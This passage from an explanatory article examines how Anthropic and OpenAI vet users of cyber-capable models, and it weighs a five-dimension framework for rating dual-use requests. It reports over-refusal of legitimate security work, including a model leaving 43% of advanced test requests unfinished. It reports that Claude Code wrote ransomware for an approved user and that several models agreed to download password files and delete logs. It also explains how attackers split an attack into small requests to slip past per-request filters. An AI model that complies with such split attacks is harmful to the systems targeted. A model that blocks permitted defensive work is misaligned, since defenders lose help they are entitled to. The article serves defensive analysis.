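An approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that attackers who control someone's email or phone number may try to use it to get into their ChatGPT account. A physical security key makes this much harder. Attackers have also used stolen API keys to run Claude, and replacing keys every week limits how long a stolen one works.

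Stronger security also makes it easier for users to lock themselves out. Someone who loses their sign-in methods can use a recovery key, but OpenAI makes them wait 48 hours to finish recovering the account. If they have also lost their recovery keys, they may lose the account permanently.

The companies want to keep conversations because they can't find misuse in data they never store. Anthropic normally has people review automated safety flags. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support such reviews, so most Bedrock customers can't join the programme.

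Anthropic is also cautious about letting approved companies pass the model on to their customers. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. Someone who receives only a finished patch can't ask for an exploit instead. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, uses Mythos to search a company's code and gives the user only a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The list could still help an attacker who uploaded somebody else's code, but much less than direct access to Mythos would.

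### Who waits and who is left out

Neither company has published an approval rate, and the only figures for waiting times are Anthropic's targets. In July, Anthropic aimed to answer within two business days. It changed the target to seven business days when the three tiers opened in October. By early December, the targets were two days for Defense access and two weeks for Red Team access, but high demand was delaying Red Team reviews. The Specialized tier has no target.

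Some applicants have waited less. Helton's approval took a few days, and a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. But rejected applicants may be less likely to write about it. The researcher suspects that Anthropic looks for public work connected to a named organisation, such as conference talks or credits for finding flaws. Beginners don't have these yet. In July, Anthropic expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake.

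Independent penetration testers are the most clearly disadvantaged. Anthropic's Red Team tier and OpenAI's Daybreak Red accept only organisations, so a freelancer with ten years' experience gets the same access as a hobbyist. The freelancer could set up a company, but a company without an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw would need a second certified tester and a year of trading to qualify.

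Firms that work for clients need more than one approval from Anthropic. A tier covers only an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty work, so a penetration-testing company must also apply separately for each service it sells, and it can do so only after Anthropic has approved it for a tier. Anthropic aims to decide on these service applications in about a week. Even if Anthropic met its targets for both decisions, the firm would wait about three weeks before it could use its new access on a client's systems. Using that access for clients without approval is grounds for removal.

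OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if the owner has explicitly authorised it, but doesn't let them pass their access on to customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate partner programme for companies that want to build the models into a service. Its members include IBM, NCC Group and Cloudflare. A hospital without its own security team could get help through one of these partners, but it would have to pay.

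Location can also exclude people. OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access and whether the capabilities could end up elsewhere. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A European electricity company applying for the Specialized tier has to accept a review that involves a foreign government.

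Neither company mentions students among the people its programme is for. A university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation, but a student on the free plan can't apply alone, and anyone under 18 is too young for Daybreak. A physical key and a paid subscription are also a lot to ask of a student who wants to finish a practice exercise.

Waiting for approval causes the most harm when someone first runs into a block during a break-in. Hugging Face switched models so quickly that even a two-day review would have saved it little time, if any. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. Anthropic's targets include no faster route for emergencies. OpenCode reportedly had to get verified access while dealing with a breach. Security teams can avoid this by applying in advance, but a hospital with two IT staff may not know the programme exists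 until a request fails.

Some people decide not to apply. The engineer techtipsy, whose one-line fix was blocked, used GLM 5.3 through a European host instead, and points out that nobody needs to submit an application with a government ID to buy a knife. The complaint is fair for someone repairing their own product, but less persuasive for a model that can break into a hardened company network.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm that Anthropic rejects may lose work to an approved competitor. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

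### Approved users still get blocked

Both companies warn that filters may still block legitimate work after approval. GPT-5.5-Cyber, one of the early specialised models, left 43% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test unfinished, and OpenAI says researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

Some blocks result from settings rather than from how a filter classifies a request. Daybreak is off by default, so a verified user who forgets to turn it on gets the standard filters. Anthropic treats a person's Claude account and their developer account as separate organisations, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. If a company using the developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 Red Team users, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes someone.

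OpenAI has also removed people's access by mistake. It cut off some individual Blue users after correcting a technical error in its verification process, and apologised. Those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

Approval can also let too much through. After joining Anthropic's programme in spring 2026, Helton found that Claude Code would write ransomware, even though the approval email had said it would not. This was one person's test, and the filters have changed since, but it suggests that loosening a filter for dual-use work can also weaken it against work meant to stay forbidden.

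### Judging the request on five dimensions

Linder and colleagues want to compare how much an answer would help an attacker with how much it would help defenders. In rough form:

value to an attacker = added chance that the attack succeeds × harm if it does

value to defenders = benefit to one defender × number of defenders who ask

The framework estimates the value to attackers from a single answer, because a few capable attackers cause most of the harm. For defenders, it counts the benefit across everyone who might ask. None of these quantities is easy to measure, so the framework uses five ratings instead.

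| Dimension | What it measures | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of the work of an attack the answer would do | Almost none; nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could cause | Negligible; catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Anyone could do it; ten or more years of experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible; essential |
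| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest people make such requests | Almost never; routinely |

The ratings can differ for requests that look nearly identical. The researchers compare two requests for ways to make a program run automatically, one on a Windows computer and one on a type of Cisco network device. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same category. But Windows administrators do this quite often, and antivirus software can probably detect an intruder who does it. On the Cisco device, the task is rarer, harder and less likely to be noticed, so experts gave it a higher risk rating.

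Here is how the experts rated a defensive request and an offensive one:

| Dimension | Review a company's internet address records and suggest settings that make its website and emails harder to fake | Use cloud login details to find and download files that may contain passwords, then delete the activity logs |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Almost none | Meaningful |
| Risk | Medium | Medium |
| Complexity | 3–10 years' experience | 1–3 years' experience |
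| Defensive benefit | Significant | Limited |
| Frequency | Quite uncommon | Low |

Each company can decide which combinations to allow. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit, so it would refuse both requests. Refusing the first would be a mistake, and Linder and colleagues agree that this policy is too strict. The other two policies use all five ratings, and both allow the first request.

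One of those two policies allows a third request, and the other refuses it. A user asks to turn off security alerts for traffic to certain addresses outside business hours. A company might want this for its nightly backups, and a thief might want it to copy data unnoticed. The experts rated the contribution as minimal, the benefit as moderate and the risk as medium.

The kind of help that Hugging Face needed would probably rate well under the framework. The experts rated the defensive benefit of a similar request, to search a network log for signs of an intrusion, as "significant". Penetration testers would gain less, because the framework gives an exploit the same ratings whether or not the tester has a contract.

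### How well does it work?

To develop the framework, security experts wrote benign, dual-use and malicious requests and rated them without considering the stated purpose. They then looked for pairs with the same ratings that seemed to deserve different treatment. Each pair was a reason to add a dimension or change a definition, and they continued until they could find no more obvious examples.

This is a sensible way to design a framework, but it doesn't show how well the framework works. Linder and colleagues built no classifier and report no false positive rate, so nobody knows whether software could apply the ratings accurately. Even the experts sometimes disagreed, such as about how much experience it takes to extract data from a Windows password database. The researchers call the frequency ratings highly subjective and recommend basing them on real usage data.

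The paper shows that existing models could do better. Three leading models agreed to download the password files and delete the logs, but refused to help someone collect posts from a website that tries to block automated programs. The same three models had refused the password request when it came with an openly malicious introduction.

Linder and colleagues take this as a reason to ignore the stated purpose, but a stated bad purpose is more informative than a stated good one. Anyone can claim to be a tester, whereas an honest user has little reason to announce a plan to steal passwords. Anthropic's rule against stated malicious intent uses this difference, and a content-based filter could too, without trusting anyone's claim to have permission.

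### Splitting an attack into parts

An attacker can get around a filter that rates each request separately. If a policy refuses any answer that would do more than 30% of the work of an attack, someone could divide the work into ten equal requests, so that each answer does only 10%. In the password example, an intruder could make three requests that administrators also make: a list of file names on Monday, a script for copying files on Tuesday and advice on log settings on Wednesday.

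The researchers acknowledge the problem and cite the 2025 spying campaign that relied on Claude Code. Individual requests in such a campaign can look harmless even when each one is rated correctly. The researchers call their framework "necessary but not sufficient" and say companies should also look for patterns across requests.

That would catch some attacks split across several requests, but it could produce more false positives, because security terms build up in an honest incident responder's conversation too. An attacker could also spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

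Verification helps with the first of these tricks. Opening ten anonymous accounts is easy, but getting ten verified accounts requires ten believable identities. Verification can't stop an attacker from using another company's model for part of the work.

### Using both

The two approaches fail in different ways:

| | Judging the person | Judging the request |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | Fewer for approved users, no change for everyone else | Possibly fewer for everyone, but honest exploit writers may still be refused |
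| Missed attacks | Stolen accounts and dishonest professionals | Attacks split into small requests |
| Privacy | Needs identity documents and usually stored conversations | Needs no identity, unless it also tracks requests over time |
| Speed | Days or weeks before the first use | Immediate |
| Fairness | Favours established organisations in accepted countries | Same rules for everyone, but rare tasks may get a lower rating |

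Checking the person and judging the request also complement each other. In the blocking rule, checking the person changes p, the chance that a request is malicious. Judging the content gives better estimates of H, the harm a wrong answer could do, and C, the cost of refusing an honest user. A company needs all three to set a sensible threshold.

Linder and colleagues suggest using their ratings to write a different policy for each level of verification. Anthropic and OpenAI already do something similar, since each of their tiers unlocks certain kinds of work. But Anthropic asks for identification even for some tasks that help defenders a lot and attackers little. If it used the ratings to decide which tasks need verification, it could open log analysis to everyone and ask for identification only from people who want exploits. Under that policy, Hugging Face's team could have analyzed its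 log without applying for access.

A better combination would not solve the problem of consent. A verified tester with a legitimate reason to write exploits can aim one at a company that never agreed to a test. AI companies could ask the target's owner for proof of consent. Anthropic already has applicants run a command to show that they administer a cloud account. A client could similarly approve a test by placing a code from the AI company on its server. The filter would then allow attacks on that server until the contract ended. An intruder who already controlled the server could also place the code there, so the method would best protect systems that nobody has broken into yet.
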